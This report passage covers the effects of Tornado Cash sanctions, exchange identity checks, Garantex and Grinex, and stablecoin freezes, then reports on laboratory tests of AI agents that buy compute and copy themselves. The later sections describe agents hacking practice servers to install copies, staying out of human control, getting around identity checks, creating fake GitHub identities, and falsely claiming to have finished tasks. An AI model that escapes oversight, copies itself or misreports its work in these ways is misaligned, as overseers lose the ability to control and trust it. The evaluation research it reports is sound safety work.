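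The legal explanation gets some support from builders' response to an August 2023 ruling by a federal court in Texas that OFAC could sanction smart contracts. By the end of that month, several large builders that had routinely included the mixer's transactions had stopped, and builders responsible for about 89% of blocks were leaving them out. Over half of the blocks that still included them came from two builders, Titan and Faith, and towards the end of the year nearly all came from Titan. Brownworth and colleagues took this as a sign that Ethereum's resistance to censorship was surprisingly fragile.

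Yet the transactions kept going through. The share of blocks containing one fell only slightly after the ruling, and the drop was barely statistically significant. With Titan and Faith excluded, the share fell by roughly two-thirds. Titan built about 10.6% of blocks, so even if it had been the only willing builder, a mixer transaction would have waited about two minutes on average, which is at most a nuisance for someone who plans to leave money in the pool for days. The mixer would have been completely blocked only if every builder had refused, including many small ones and any newcomer, along with every proposer able to assemble a block without a builder.

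Even the strictest builders checked for little more than direct transactions with the mixer. Liu and colleagues examined 6.79 million blocks from the whole sanctions period and found three large builders that followed the sanctions. One of them, rsync-builder, produced over 734,000 blocks with no direct transactions with the mixer's four ETH pools. But it included transactions from addresses that had received money from the mixer at almost exactly the rate expected of a builder with no filter.

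### The courts and the delisting

Six Ethereum users sued the Treasury in September 2022 in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. They lost in the 2023 ruling that changed the builders' behavior, but won on appeal in November 2024.

US sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or group has an interest, so the appeal depended on whether Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts were property. The appeals court reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that an owner can keep others out. Nobody could stop anyone from using these contracts, including the North Korean hackers OFAC was trying to stop, so the court held that they were not property and that OFAC had no power to sanction them. The ruling didn't protect contracts that somebody can still change, and the judges left any update to the law to Congress.

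On March 21, 2025, the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the sanctions list, which made it possible to study the effect of lifting the sanctions as well as imposing them. The abstract of Cristodaro and colleagues' study reports a limited recovery, but the body of the paper finds no resurgence on any of the three blockchains. Their data end on June 19, less than three months after the delisting, which was probably too early to tell whether Tornado Cash would recover.

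Bitquery, using data up to August 2026, found that deposits to Tornado Cash rose by 69% in April 2025, the first full month without sanctions, and that the number of wallets making them more than doubled. The mixer received about 43 deposits a day in the second half of 2024 and 159 a day a year later. It received 11,419 deposits in July 2026, its highest monthly total ever.

That record overstates the recovery, because about 65% of the July deposits were of the smallest size, 0.1 ETH, and together these made up 0.6% of the money. Use did recover, but many earlier users stayed away. The mixer has about a third fewer depositors than before the sanctions, and the hundred largest now supply 42% of the ether, up from 24%. On November 5, 2025, what looks like a single coordinated group deposited almost 107,000 ETH, the most in any one day.

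One possible reason is that the criminal case against Roman Storm, one of the developers, is still open. In August 2025, a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but couldn't agree on the money laundering and sanctions evasion charges. The conviction surprised some people in the industry. Nadler and Schär note that Treasury guidance distinguishes between mixing services, which need a license as money transmitters, and suppliers of mixing software, which don't.

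Prosecutors want to try Storm again on the other two charges. The judge has set the new trial for April 26, 2027, but still has to decide whether to acquit Storm instead, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). His existing conviction carries up to five years in prison, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group.

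Americans may now use the mixer, but they might not feel entirely safe doing so. At an April 2026 hearing, a prosecutor implied that anyone whose funds had mixed with criminal funds could also be liable, according to Protos' *Judge can’t decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*. The law is much clearer about mixers that somebody operates. A federal appeals court has upheld the conviction of the operator of Bitcoin Fog, an older mixing service, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

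### Who left and who stayed

The Treasury wanted to stop criminals from using the mixer. It is hard to judge whether it succeeded, because the mixer's design obscures whose deposits stopped.

Wu and Bear examined where depositors got their money. Before the sanctions, about 14% had received it directly from a centralized crypto exchange, which usually checks its customers' identities. Afterwards, fewer than 3% had. The share with money from unidentified addresses rose from 76% to 95%. Many more depositors also used the mixer within a day of creating their wallet, which Wu and Bear consider typical of people trying to avoid identification. They conclude that lawful users left while criminals adapted.

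This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only a small part of the decline. Liu and colleagues counted 39,397 depositing addresses before the sanctions and 9,175 during them. Combining the two studies gives only rough figures, because their periods differ. The number of depositors with money from an exchange fell from about 5,500 to fewer than 300, while the number without it fell from about 34,000 to 9,000, or by nearly three-quarters. Some of the depositors without exchange money were surely lawful users too, since plenty of people keep crypto outside exchanges. Some of the missing exchange customers may also still be using the mixer with money that no longer comes straight from an exchange.

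Liu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on criminals' use of Tornado Cash under the sanctions. They searched a public database of Ethereum thefts and hacks with losses above $100,000 and found 60 in which the attackers laundered the proceeds during the sanctions. Tornado Cash was the main method in 47 of these (78%). On each of the three busiest days for deposits under the sanctions, a single thief accounted for between 77% and 99.5% of the day's total.

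The 78% figure shows that thieves could still use the mixer after the sanctions. It doesn't show whether the sanctions reduced that use, because Liu and colleagues give no comparable figure for the years before 2022. The figure also counts incidents rather than money, and it leaves out crimes such as drug sales and ransomware, where criminals may behave differently.

Other users switched to different tools. Wu and Bear found that one of them, Railgun, grew from 13% of Ethereum mixer transactions in 2022 to about 70% in 2025, when Tornado Cash had 25%. Railgun checks deposits against lists of addresses linked to hacks, scams and sanctions, and its users can later prove, without revealing anything else, that their money passed the check. Wu and Bear think this attracted people who wanted privacy while staying on good terms with exchanges.

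If so, the displacement to Railgun was partly a success for the Treasury, since these people moved to a service with some screening. But Liu and colleagues traced about 15,800 ETH that went from Tornado Cash into Railgun before the first recorded refusal, in June 2024. Railgun returned only 22% of the roughly 2,300 ETH that followed.

Criminals also tried other mixers, some of which the authorities then sanctioned or seized. Wu and Bear write that by 2025 the most sophisticated criminals had largely given up on mixers and were moving money between blockchains instead. That may be true of some groups, but it is hard to reconcile with the 78% figure, which covers incidents up to March 2025. In November 2026, a hacker who had stolen $270 million began moving tens of millions of it through a mixer (Barrington 2026, *A Hacker Who Stole $270 Million Is Moving It Into Tornado Cash*).

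### How little illicit money might have left

None of the four studies estimates how much of the money that entered the mixer under the sanctions was criminal, but it is still possible to set a lower bound on the sanctions' effect on criminals.

Nadler and Schär cite estimates by blockchain analytics firms that almost 30% of the money deposited before the sanctions came from illicit activity. Suppose that the mixer took in 100 units before the sanctions, 30 of them illicit. A fall of 71% leaves 29 units. In the extreme case where all of these are illicit, illicit volume has fallen only from 30 to 29, or by about 3%. In general, if i is the illicit share before and f is the fall in total volume, then

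smallest possible fall in illicit volume = 1 − (1 − f) / i

With f = 0.71 and i = 0.30, this gives 1 − 0.29 / 0.30, or about 0.03. Illicit money could therefore have fallen by between about 3% and 100%, depending on how much of the remaining money was illicit.

| Illicit share of what remained | Fall in illicit volume | Fall in lawful volume |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (unchanged) | 71% | 71% |
| 50% | 52% | 79% |
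| 70% | 32% | 88% |
| 100% | 3% | 100% |

The last row is almost certainly too pessimistic, because it holds only if every lawful user left, including the few who still came straight from an exchange. The middle rows seem more plausible, given the changes that Wu and Bear found, but they are not estimates.

The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- The 30% estimate is right, and applies to the same deposits and the same period as the 71% fall. The firms could only count money that they had managed to link to a crime, so the true share may have been higher.
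- Both figures measure value in the same way. The 71% is in ETH, and the result could be different in dollars.
- The comparison is with the past, and not with what would have happened without sanctions. If thefts of crypto were rising anyway, a small fall could still be an achievement.
- Only money in Tornado Cash counts. Criminals who moved to another service appear as a success here, even if they laundered just as much.

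The result is also very sensitive to the starting illicit share. At 25% instead of 30%, illicit volume could have risen by up to 16%. At 100%, it must have fallen by the full 71%. The Treasury's figure of $7 billion would put the share close to 100%, since Bitquery recorded total deposits of about $7.4 billion by the end of June 2022. But the Treasury probably counted nearly all deposits as laundering, whoever made them.

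### Did the sanctions work?

Bitquery says the sanctions reduced use of Tornado Cash. Most deposits stopped within two months, use stayed low for two and a half years, and it picked up as soon as the sanctions ended. The quick recovery is strong evidence that the sanctions, rather than a loss of interest in privacy or a weak crypto market, had kept people away. Many believers in unstoppable code would have predicted a smaller effect, because nobody could switch the program off.

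On this view, the sanctions worked partly by driving away lawful users. Thieves had been hiding among them, and a thief whose deposits make up 99.5% of a day's total is easier to follow than one whose deposits make up 5%. But older deposits still provide cover, and the pools never came close to emptying. Thieves kept coming back, so they evidently thought the cover was good enough.

Wu and Bear share the opposing view that the sanctions mostly punished people who had done nothing wrong. People with a reputation, a job or an exchange account have more to lose from breaking sanctions than a hacker who is already facing prison, so one would expect lawful users to leave first. The evidence on exchange customers fits this, as does the mixer's continued use in most of the big thefts. Lawful users probably did leave in greater proportion, but confirming this would require data on the illicit share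 of the mixer's use after August 2022.

OFAC had better results against services with someone in charge. Ari Redbord, head of policy at the analytics firm TRM Labs, told DL News that sanctions had succeeded against centralized exchanges such as Suex and Bitzlato, but that Tornado Cash was more complicated. The authorities can close an exchange, which cuts off its lawful and criminal customers alike, but they could only make Tornado Cash harder or riskier to use, and criminals were the customers most willing to put up with that.

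## Identity checks at crypto exchanges

A crypto exchange is easier to regulate than Tornado Cash was, because it is a company with staff, bank accounts and custody of its customers' money. Most shops and landlords don't take crypto, so a thief with $1 million of it will usually want to sell some for dollars, and an exchange is the easiest place to do that. The exchange normally holds the keys to any crypto deposited there, so it can refuse to pay out.

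The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. Its *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) describes exchanges as potential "critical choke points" for recovering stolen crypto. Criminals seem to find exchanges hard to avoid. *Assessing the Impact of Sanctions in the Crypto Ecosystem* (2024) reports that sanctioned groups prefer to cash out through well-known, reliable exchanges. There are other ways to cash out. For example, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) found couriers in Miami, London and other cities who bring banknotes to people who want to sell crypto, but an agent has little use for physical cash.

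### What an exchange has to do

A US exchange collects a name, an address and a government-issued identity document from anyone who opens an account. It must also screen transactions against OFAC's sanctions list and report suspicious activity and transactions above certain sizes to the government, according to Georgetown University's *Illicit Finance* (2025). If it receives a lawful order to freeze an account, it must comply.

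Crypto exchanges also monitor what customers do with their accounts. They have an advantage over banks because they can use the public ledger to see where a deposit was before it arrived. Analytics firms sell software that labels addresses linked to thefts or sanctioned groups. An exchange may therefore notice that a deposit came from a hacked wallet three transfers ago, even if the customer's passport is genuine.

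FATF's standards also include the Travel Rule, which requires an exchange that sends crypto for a customer to tell the receiving exchange who is sending it and who is meant to get it. Otherwise, each exchange would know only its own side of the transfer.

If an agent that no one directs uses someone else's account to get past the first identity check, the exchange will probably have to catch it by its behavior. Reports to the government don't stop an agent by themselves, but they can help investigators afterwards.

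### How many countries apply the rules

FATF extended its standards to crypto in 2018 and 2019, but each country has to turn them into law and enforce them. By April 2026, FATF had published grades for 149 countries and territories on the crypto standard (FATF, 2026). One complied fully, 51 largely, 64 partially and 33 not at all. The share that complied fully or largely rose from 30% to 35% in a year.

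These grades mainly concern the rules as written. In a separate survey, 91 of 109 countries said they had passed a law on the Travel Rule, but 55 of those 91 had never taken supervisory or enforcement action over it. (FATF's summary puts this at "almost half", but it is 60%.) In FATF's network, 58 of the 205 jurisdictions didn't answer the survey, and FATF assumes they have made no progress.

The countries with the weakest supervision may matter more than the average country, just as a few hosts that never act against agents can keep a population of them going. According to FATF, some exchanges base themselves in such countries and look for customers elsewhere, including in countries where they have no license. Some ask for less identification and charge lower prices because they spend less on compliance.

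An offshore exchange can also open an account at a licensed one by posing as an ordinary customer. FATF notes that far more money passes through such an account than a normal customer would trade, but that it may still be a tiny share of the licensed exchange's business. The licensed exchange is in effect serving thousands of customers but has checked only one. A company that resells access to an AI model could create the same problem for the model's provider.

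Researchers quoted by Verdict, a business technology news site, doubted that strict exchanges could achieve much while they accepted money from lax ones. They argued that once dirty money has mixed with other money at a lax exchange, it becomes "virtually untraceable" and can go anywhere. That seems too pessimistic, because a strict exchange can treat every deposit from a lax one as suspect if it is willing to turn away paying customers.

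### Whether customers change their behavior

The best evidence on how identity checks (KYC) affect customers comes from ShapeShift, an exchange that let people swap one cryptocurrency for another and did not introduce the checks until 2018. *Tracing Transactions Across Cryptocurrency Ledgers* (2018) compares the number of daily transactions in three privacy coins (currencies designed to be harder to trace) in the month before the checks began and the month after.

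| Coin | Customers paid in it | Customers received it |
|---|---|---|
| Monero | 136 → 47 a day (−65%) | 316 → 62 a day (−80%) |
| Dash | 128 → 81 a day (−37%) | 103 → 42 a day (−59%) |
| Zcash | 164 → 116 a day (−29%) | 69 → 43 a day (−38%) |

Among the eight currencies compared, trading fell most in Monero and Dash, which suggests that the checks deterred customers who wanted privacy more than they deterred others. There is no way to tell how many of these customers were criminals, or whether they moved to an exchange without checks. One month is also a short period to judge from, because crypto trading varies a lot from month to month.

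Nershi (2020), in *How Strong Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations in Practice?*, looked for signs that customers were avoiding identity checks. FATF's rules required exchanges to identify anyone making a transaction of at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Nershi recorded bitcoin and ether trades at 60 large exchanges in July and August 2020, just after the deadline for countries to adopt the rules. If customers were avoiding identification, unusually many trades should fall just below the threshold.

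Nershi predicted from exchanges' incentives that they would screen customers less carefully below the identification threshold than above it. An inspector can easily verify that an exchange identified everyone above the threshold, so exchanges do this. The rules also require them to look for risky customers below it, but an inspector can hardly tell whether they tried. The evidence fit this prediction, including at exchanges in developed countries, and the extent of the problem varied widely from one country to another.

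Nershi calls the pattern suspicious activity but doesn't claim it proves money laundering. The public trading data contain no names, so ten trades of $950 could come from one person or from ten. Many exchanges have also tightened their checks since 2020. But the point about inspectors probably applies to any threshold, including the one Egan and Heim proposed for compute. Even a very active agent, spending $75 a day, would take about 13 days to reach $1,000.

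### Binance and Garantex

In November 2023, Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, pleaded guilty to breaking US laws on money laundering and sanctions and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, also pleaded guilty and resigned as chief executive. For years, Binance had let customers withdraw up to two bitcoin a day after giving only an email address. Under the settlement, it had to accept outside monitors to check its compliance.

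Binance stayed in business, and it had a lot to lose if it didn't cooperate. A global exchange needs banks that will deal with it, and most large banks want to stay on good terms with the US authorities. That pressure was much weaker on Garantex, a Moscow exchange that OFAC sanctioned in April 2022 for handling over $100 million in illicit transactions.

Garantex's average monthly inflows rose from $621 million to $1.3 billion after the sanctions, according to figures from the analytics firm Chainalysis in Blockworks' *OFAC Sanctions' Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. Chainalysis thought this was because Garantex and most of its users were in Russia, which doesn't enforce US sanctions. OFAC sanctioned Hydra, an online drug market, in the same month, and Hydra's inflows dropped to zero because police seized it at the same time.

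Almost three years later, on March 6, 2025, US, German and Finnish authorities seized Garantex's web domain and froze more than $26 million. US prosecutors charged two of its executives the next day, and one was reportedly arrested in India soon afterwards, according to the law firm Willkie (2025).

But Garantex had a replacement ready. According to TRM Labs' *Garantex, Grinex, and the A7A5 Token*, the business moved to Grinex, an exchange registered in Kyrgyzstan in December 2024, three months before the raid. Garantex had begun moving money into A7A5, a new token tied to the ruble, in January 2025. Within days of the raid, Telegram channels linked to Garantex were advertising Grinex, which had a nearly identical website. Customers whose money the authorities had frozen received the same amount in A7A5.

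OFAC sanctioned Grinex in August 2025. Global Ledger's *Sanctions Cut Grinex Volumes, but CEX Reliance Rises* has figures for the months before and after, which the table lists alongside those for Garantex.

| Exchange and period | Situation | Average inflow per month |
|---|---|---|
| Garantex, January to April 2022 | Before sanctions | $621 million |
| Garantex, until October 2022 | After sanctions | $1.3 billion |
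| Grinex, March to August 2025 | After the raid on Garantex, before sanctions on Grinex | About $660 million |
| Grinex, August to November 2025 | After sanctions on Grinex | About $235 million |

On these figures, the sanctions cut Grinex's business by 65%, though Global Ledger says about 60%. The real fall could be much smaller than 65%, because Global Ledger counted only Tether's USDT, so customers who switched to A7A5 would show up as a decline. Protos' *Has Garantex-linked Grinex dodged sanctions to move $6 billion?* also reports that the Financial Times found Grinex had moved billions of dollars after the sanctions.

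About half of the USDT that entered and left Grinex came from or went to the ten biggest exchanges, both before and after OFAC publicly sanctioned Grinex. After the sanctions, that was still $244 million a month. These exchanges have the most staff and software for spotting such transfers, but some may not have recognized Grinex's addresses, since TRM Labs says Garantex ran a network designed to hide which wallets were its own.

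Deposits from sources that Global Ledger considers high-risk fell much faster than total inflows, from roughly $78 million a month to $3 million, or from 11.8% of inflows to 1.4%. This looks like the opposite of what happened under the Tornado Cash sanctions, when lawful users seem to have left first. The drop may be a real success, or criminals may have moved to addresses that nobody had labeled yet.

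Most of Garantex's trading was never traced to crime. *Cryptocurrencies as Instruments of Sanctions Evasion*, a master's thesis (Wiltse, 2025), puts the exchange's total trading at about $96 billion, with at least $1.3 billion (1.4%) linked to ransomware gangs, dark web sellers and sanctioned oligarchs. The linked amount includes only what investigators could identify.

A theft of $13.74 million led the crypto exchange Grinex to suspend operations in April 2026, after it had operated under sanctions for eight months. Grinex blamed Western intelligence agencies, according to The Hacker News' *$13.74M Hack Shuts Down Sanctioned Grinex* (2026).

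### Who controls a decentralized service

Decentralized finance (DeFi) means trading, lending and other financial services that run on smart contracts. Many of these services are presented as having no operator. FATF's standards don't cover the software, but they do cover any person who has "control or sufficient influence" over the service. Anyone who owns or operates a service in practice is covered, even if they call it decentralized.

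FATF suggests several things to look for:

- Someone can change, pause or shut down the contracts, or set the fees.
- A few people hold most of the tokens that carry votes.
- Fees and profits flow to particular people.
- One company runs the website that most customers use, or pays the main developers.

The best-known case concerns Ooki DAO, a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), which is a group that makes decisions through token votes. The company bZeroX had handed the DAO control of its trading software, and the company's founders told their community that this would help them avoid regulation. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued the DAO and pointed out that the founders still held tokens and could propose and vote on changes.

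In June 2023, a federal judge ruled that the DAO counted as a "person" under the law and ordered it to pay about $643,000. Nobody defended it in court, so the ruling is a weak precedent. Still, the case shows that a group can't escape the law just by replacing its managers with a vote, at least if regulators can prove who the voters are.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, had argued more generally in 2021 that full decentralization is an illusion. No one can write a program that covers every situation, so someone has to be able to decide what to do in the situations it doesn't cover. Voting power also tends to concentrate among a few insiders. Regulators can hold those people responsible.

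Defenders of DeFi have a good counterexample in Tornado Cash, which kept working although nobody could change it. FATF accepts that some services are truly decentralized and that its standards don't apply to them. Defenders also object to treating voters as managers. Summer Mersinger, then a CFTC commissioner, dissented from the Ooki case because it made people liable for voting with their tokens.

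After a hack, the people best able to save the money are often those with keys that can pause the contracts, and FATF wants police to know who they are. Holding such a key can also be a sign of control, though FATF says that an openly disclosed emergency power may not count as one. If regulators are too strict about this, developers will have a reason to throw away their keys, and nobody will be able to pause the contracts during the next theft.

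So far, few regulators have applied the test. Of 142 countries that answered FATF's questions on DeFi, 132 hadn't identified a single service that their rules covered, four required such services to have a license, and two had issued one. Bermuda licensed a trading service that had applied voluntarily, and limited it to 1,000 active users.

When authorities suspect that someone controls a service but can't find out who, FATF recommends that they treat it as if no one controlled it and act through the companies around it, such as exchanges, stablecoin issuers and website operators. They would be in much the same position with a rogue agent whose owner is unknown or absent.

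### Freezing stablecoins

Stablecoin issuers such as Circle and Tether can also freeze money that never passes through an exchange, because the smart contract behind each token includes a list of addresses that the issuer has blocked. But a freeze can come too late. An issuer usually waits until someone has reported a theft and identified the addresses, and by then the thieves may have exchanged the stablecoins for something else. In April 2026, thieves took $285 million from Drift, a DeFi exchange, in about 12 minutes, according to FATF. Tether had much more time to act against Garantex, which OFAC had sanctioned almost three years before the March 2025 raid. Global Ledger's *Same Garantex, different sauce. New Russian exchange Grinex launched* reports that Tether froze about $28 million in Garantex's wallets shortly before the raid. That is less than Garantex took in each day at its 2022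 rate.

The other limit is that ether and bitcoin have no issuer. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.46 billion from the exchange Bybit, mostly in ether. Four months later, the authorities and companies pursuing the money had recovered only 3.8% of it, or about $55 million, according to FATF's 2025 update, cited in Comsure's *FATF urges more decisive global action to address illicit finance risks*. The result was better after thieves stole $292 million from the DeFi service KelpDAO in April 2026. About $75 million, or 26%, was frozen, and the thieves laundered the rest.

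Freezes also encourage people to build money that nobody can freeze. After a stablecoin issuer froze over $29 million belonging to Huione, a Cambodian financial group that laundered at least $4 billion, Huione launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing. But customers had to trust Huione to redeem it, and few sellers of computing power are likely to accept such a token.

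### Agents as customers

Agents already hold crypto, sometimes in large amounts. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes an agent called Lobstar Wilde that tried to tip someone $100 and accidentally sent tokens worth $450,000. That would have paid for more than 16 years of inference at $75 a day. Another agent, AIxbt, lost $100,000 to an attacker who sent it malicious commands.

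Marino and Juels argue that control is still sometimes possible where crypto leaves the blockchain, such as at exchanges and crypto ATMs. They add that an agent might learn to avoid these controls, for instance by using exchanges that barely check their customers. Agents and people also look alike on a blockchain, so an investigator may not realize that a suspicious wallet belongs to an agent.

A more basic difference between a rogue agent and a thief is what they want to buy. A thief who wants a house or a car usually needs ordinary money. The agent mainly wants inference and server time, which some companies sell for crypto (a later section covers how many), so it may never need an exchange. FATF warns that exchanges will matter less for people too as more sellers accept crypto directly.

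Marino and Juels count places where people trade crypto for goods and services as conversion points. On that view, a cloud company that accepts crypto is a conversion point, and the identity check has to happen there. If the agent pays in a major stablecoin, the issuer could also freeze its wallet. But someone would first have to find the wallet and persuade the issuer to act, and issuers have mostly dealt with much larger sums.

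Identity checks may also become less reliable. FATF reports that scammers have used fake profiles and deepfake video interviews to win victims' trust, and it wants supervisors to consider whether companies can detect such fakes. Those cases involved people deceiving other people, but an agent that could fool an exchange's identity check this way would no longer need to borrow a human's account.

Gong (2026) writes in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that in ordinary finance, an agent "cannot simply appear as a counterparty". A bank has to check identities and settle who is liable if something goes wrong. Gong expects agents to try new kinds of transactions in DeFi first, because a wallet there works the same way whether a person or a program controls it.

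Payment companies are building ways for agents to pay. Google and a group of payment firms have proposed a standard, the Agent Payments Protocol. Another standard, x402, lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. An Ethereum proposal, ERC-8004, would create registries where agents can establish an identity and a reputation.

"Know your agent" checks would cover what a company dealing with an agent wants to know: who authorized it, what it may do and how to reconstruct its actions afterwards. Gong lists these checks among the ways to keep a human or an institution accountable for what an agent does. They can get complicated because the agent may use one firm's model and another's wallet, and may pass part of the job to a second agent. Each of them might stay within its own instructions while the result goes well beyond what the owner wanted.

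These checks would help most with an agent that has an owner and then goes wrong. A company that notices a strange payment could contact the owner, who could withdraw the agent's permission to spend. An agent that has lost its owner might keep its registration for a while, since nobody would cancel it. An agent that was never registered would look for sellers that don't ask for registration, so the checks will do little against it until most sellers of inference and server time require registration.

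## Laboratory tests of agents that copy themselves and buy compute

An agent that no one directs would have to get past a provider's checks by itself or find a way to do without the provider. Researchers have tested both in laboratories, usually by giving a model a simulated website or a practice server and counting how often it succeeds. These tests measure the agent's abilities fairly well but are much less informative about providers, because the provider in a test is usually simulated or isn't looking for the agent.

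### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests new AI models for dangerous abilities. In April 2025, AISI introduced a benchmark for one of these, the ability of an AI system to spread copies of itself across the internet. AISI's *RepliBench* has 20 families of tasks in four groups:

- Obtaining resources means getting the money or computing power for new copies. One task is to sign up with a cloud company, and another is to pass an identity check.
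- Obtaining weights means getting a model's weights out of a protected system.
- Replicating onto compute means installing a working copy on another machine.
- Persistence means keeping access to that machine and staying out of human control.

AISI tested seven leading models in a sandbox and, where it could, replaced outside services such as cloud companies and payment firms with simulations. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and above 50% on the hardest versions of 9.

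The score is generous because it measures the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7% of the time scores about 50%. That may be fair for opening an account, since an agent needs only one. But a real cloud company would also see the failed sign-ups and might become suspicious before the tenth.

The models did well at navigating cloud companies' websites, choosing suitable servers and making crypto payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. But they failed the identity check completely, even though AISI had made it simple. AISI concluded that agents without human helpers would have serious trouble accessing ordinary financial services.

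AISI's results are the most direct experimental evidence that know-your-customer checks would stop an agent, but that evidence was never very strong. AISI expected the scores to improve substantially because better image generators had come out since it ran the tests. Some failures may also have happened because the models were unwilling to do the task. Models sometimes said they had finished a task without doing anything, or refused to go on after noticing that they were in a simulation. Nobody knows how the simulated check compares with the checks that exchanges and cloud companies use.

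AISI meant the benchmark mainly to identify models that probably can't spread by themselves because they can't do all the component tasks. A model that can do each task might still fail to do them in sequence. For example, if it had a 60% chance of completing each of four stages and only one attempt, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

### How the scores changed

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives later results for 11 of the 20 families. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

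The models were still best at getting compute and money, and still struggled to install copies and keep access to them. This isn't very reassuring about chokepoints, because compute providers have their best chance to refuse an agent when it tries to buy something, and models did best at that step in simulation. Their difficulties were mostly with technical work, at which models have been improving quickly.

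AISI gives no separate score for identity checks, so it is unclear whether models had learned to pass them by then. AISI thought the models were still unlikely to copy themselves successfully under real conditions, and it had not seen any model try to do so spontaneously.

By late October 2026, AISI had posted no newer self-replication scores on its blog, although it was testing much stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. During a cybersecurity test on the live internet that July, an agent created several fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub, and AISI's own monitoring flagged the activity, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026).

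### Palisade's copying experiment

RepliBench scores each step separately. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, tested the whole sequence from breaking into a server to running a copy there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 1,000 runs with ten models. In each run, an agent received one instruction to break into a practice server and set up a working model on it, then worked without human help. Palisade counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

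The four open-weight models, all from the Qwen family, copied themselves. The six closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed a Qwen model instead. The table gives the results for the first server.

| Model | Type | Successes, leaving out refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 6 of 37 (16%) | 6 of 43 (14%) |
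| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 0 of 85 | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open-weight | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open-weight | 0 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open-weight | 4 of 31 (13%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

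The success rate rose very quickly, from 6% for Opus 4 to 81% for Opus 4.6 nine months later. The samples are small, though. GPT-5.4 succeeded in 12 of 36 runs, so its true rate could easily be anywhere from 20% to 50%, and its tie with the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B may be a coincidence.

Breaking into a server was easier for the models than getting a copy working. Opus 4 took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but got a copy working in only two. Opus 4.5 also broke in every time that it didn't refuse, but usually failed at a later step. This fits AISI's finding that models struggled most with the later stages. Opus 4.6 seems to have largely overcome the problem, at least on an easy target.

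Refusals made a big difference for some models. GPT-5.4 declined to take part in 46 of its 82 runs. A refusal by a closed model also gives its provider a reason to look at the account. However, Air and colleagues found refusals inconsistent. Anyone with an open-weight model can also retrain it not to refuse.

Palisade also tested whether a copy could make further copies. In one demonstration, researchers started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada, and it spread to machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers then stopped the test, although the last copy was still able to continue.

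One successful chain shows that this is possible but not how often it would happen. In the more controlled runs, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 19% of the time at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, excluding refusals. If each copy could try only once, about one chain in a thousand would complete all three steps. But a copy that fails can try again for as long as it keeps running, so its chances depend a lot on how soon someone removes it.

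### What the experiment made easier

Air and colleagues list many ways their set-up was easier than real life. They told the agent which server to attack, and each server had a single, simple weakness and none of the defenses a company would normally add. Login details were also easier to find than usual. Every target had processors powerful enough to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding vulnerable servers of this kind is probably the main obstacle to copying in the wild, but they didn't test whether an agent could do this.

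The paper's argument about speed compares the 30 to 60 minutes needed to set up each copy with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intruder, a figure from the security firm Mandiant. If half the copies disappeared every 10 days, the takedown rate would be about 0.07 a day, and the agent could outpace the takedowns if each copy started another every two weeks. But the setup time excludes the search for a suitable server, which could take much longer than the copying, so the experiment doesn't measure the copying rate in the persistence condition.

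Palisade's test provides even less evidence about the takedown rate. Palisade had arranged for all the machines itself, so there was no victim to complain, and nobody was trying to find the agent and shut it down. A provider that did look might notice the transfer of a whole model. The largest Qwen is about 119 gigabytes, over two million times the size of the text files that an agent has to copy if its model stays with an API provider. But Air and colleagues point out that companies working on AI move files this large all the time.

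The experiment shows that some agents can get a working copy onto a poorly protected machine without opening an account anywhere. Running costs and identity checks at sign-up would then matter very little.

These numbers were out of date by late 2026, and developers may have less reason to update them. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic no longer includes self-replication among the abilities that trigger its stronger safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer treats it as a reason to delay a release.

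### Can an agent pay its own way?

An agent that rents its machines has to pay for them. Qwen3.6-27B needs a single processor, which Air and colleagues estimate costs $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. The largest Qwen model runs on two processors of a more powerful type, which together cost $120 to $192 a day.

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on the live internet for about twelve weeks, until mid-June 2026. Five used models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI through an API, and the sixth used an open-weight model on a local machine. The agents had a starting balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going before the money ran out. From May 9, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day.

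The agents earned their first income on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a collection of essays that one of them had written and put on sale. That would cover eight hours of the allowance and is less than 1% of the original $600, so the agents were far from breaking even.

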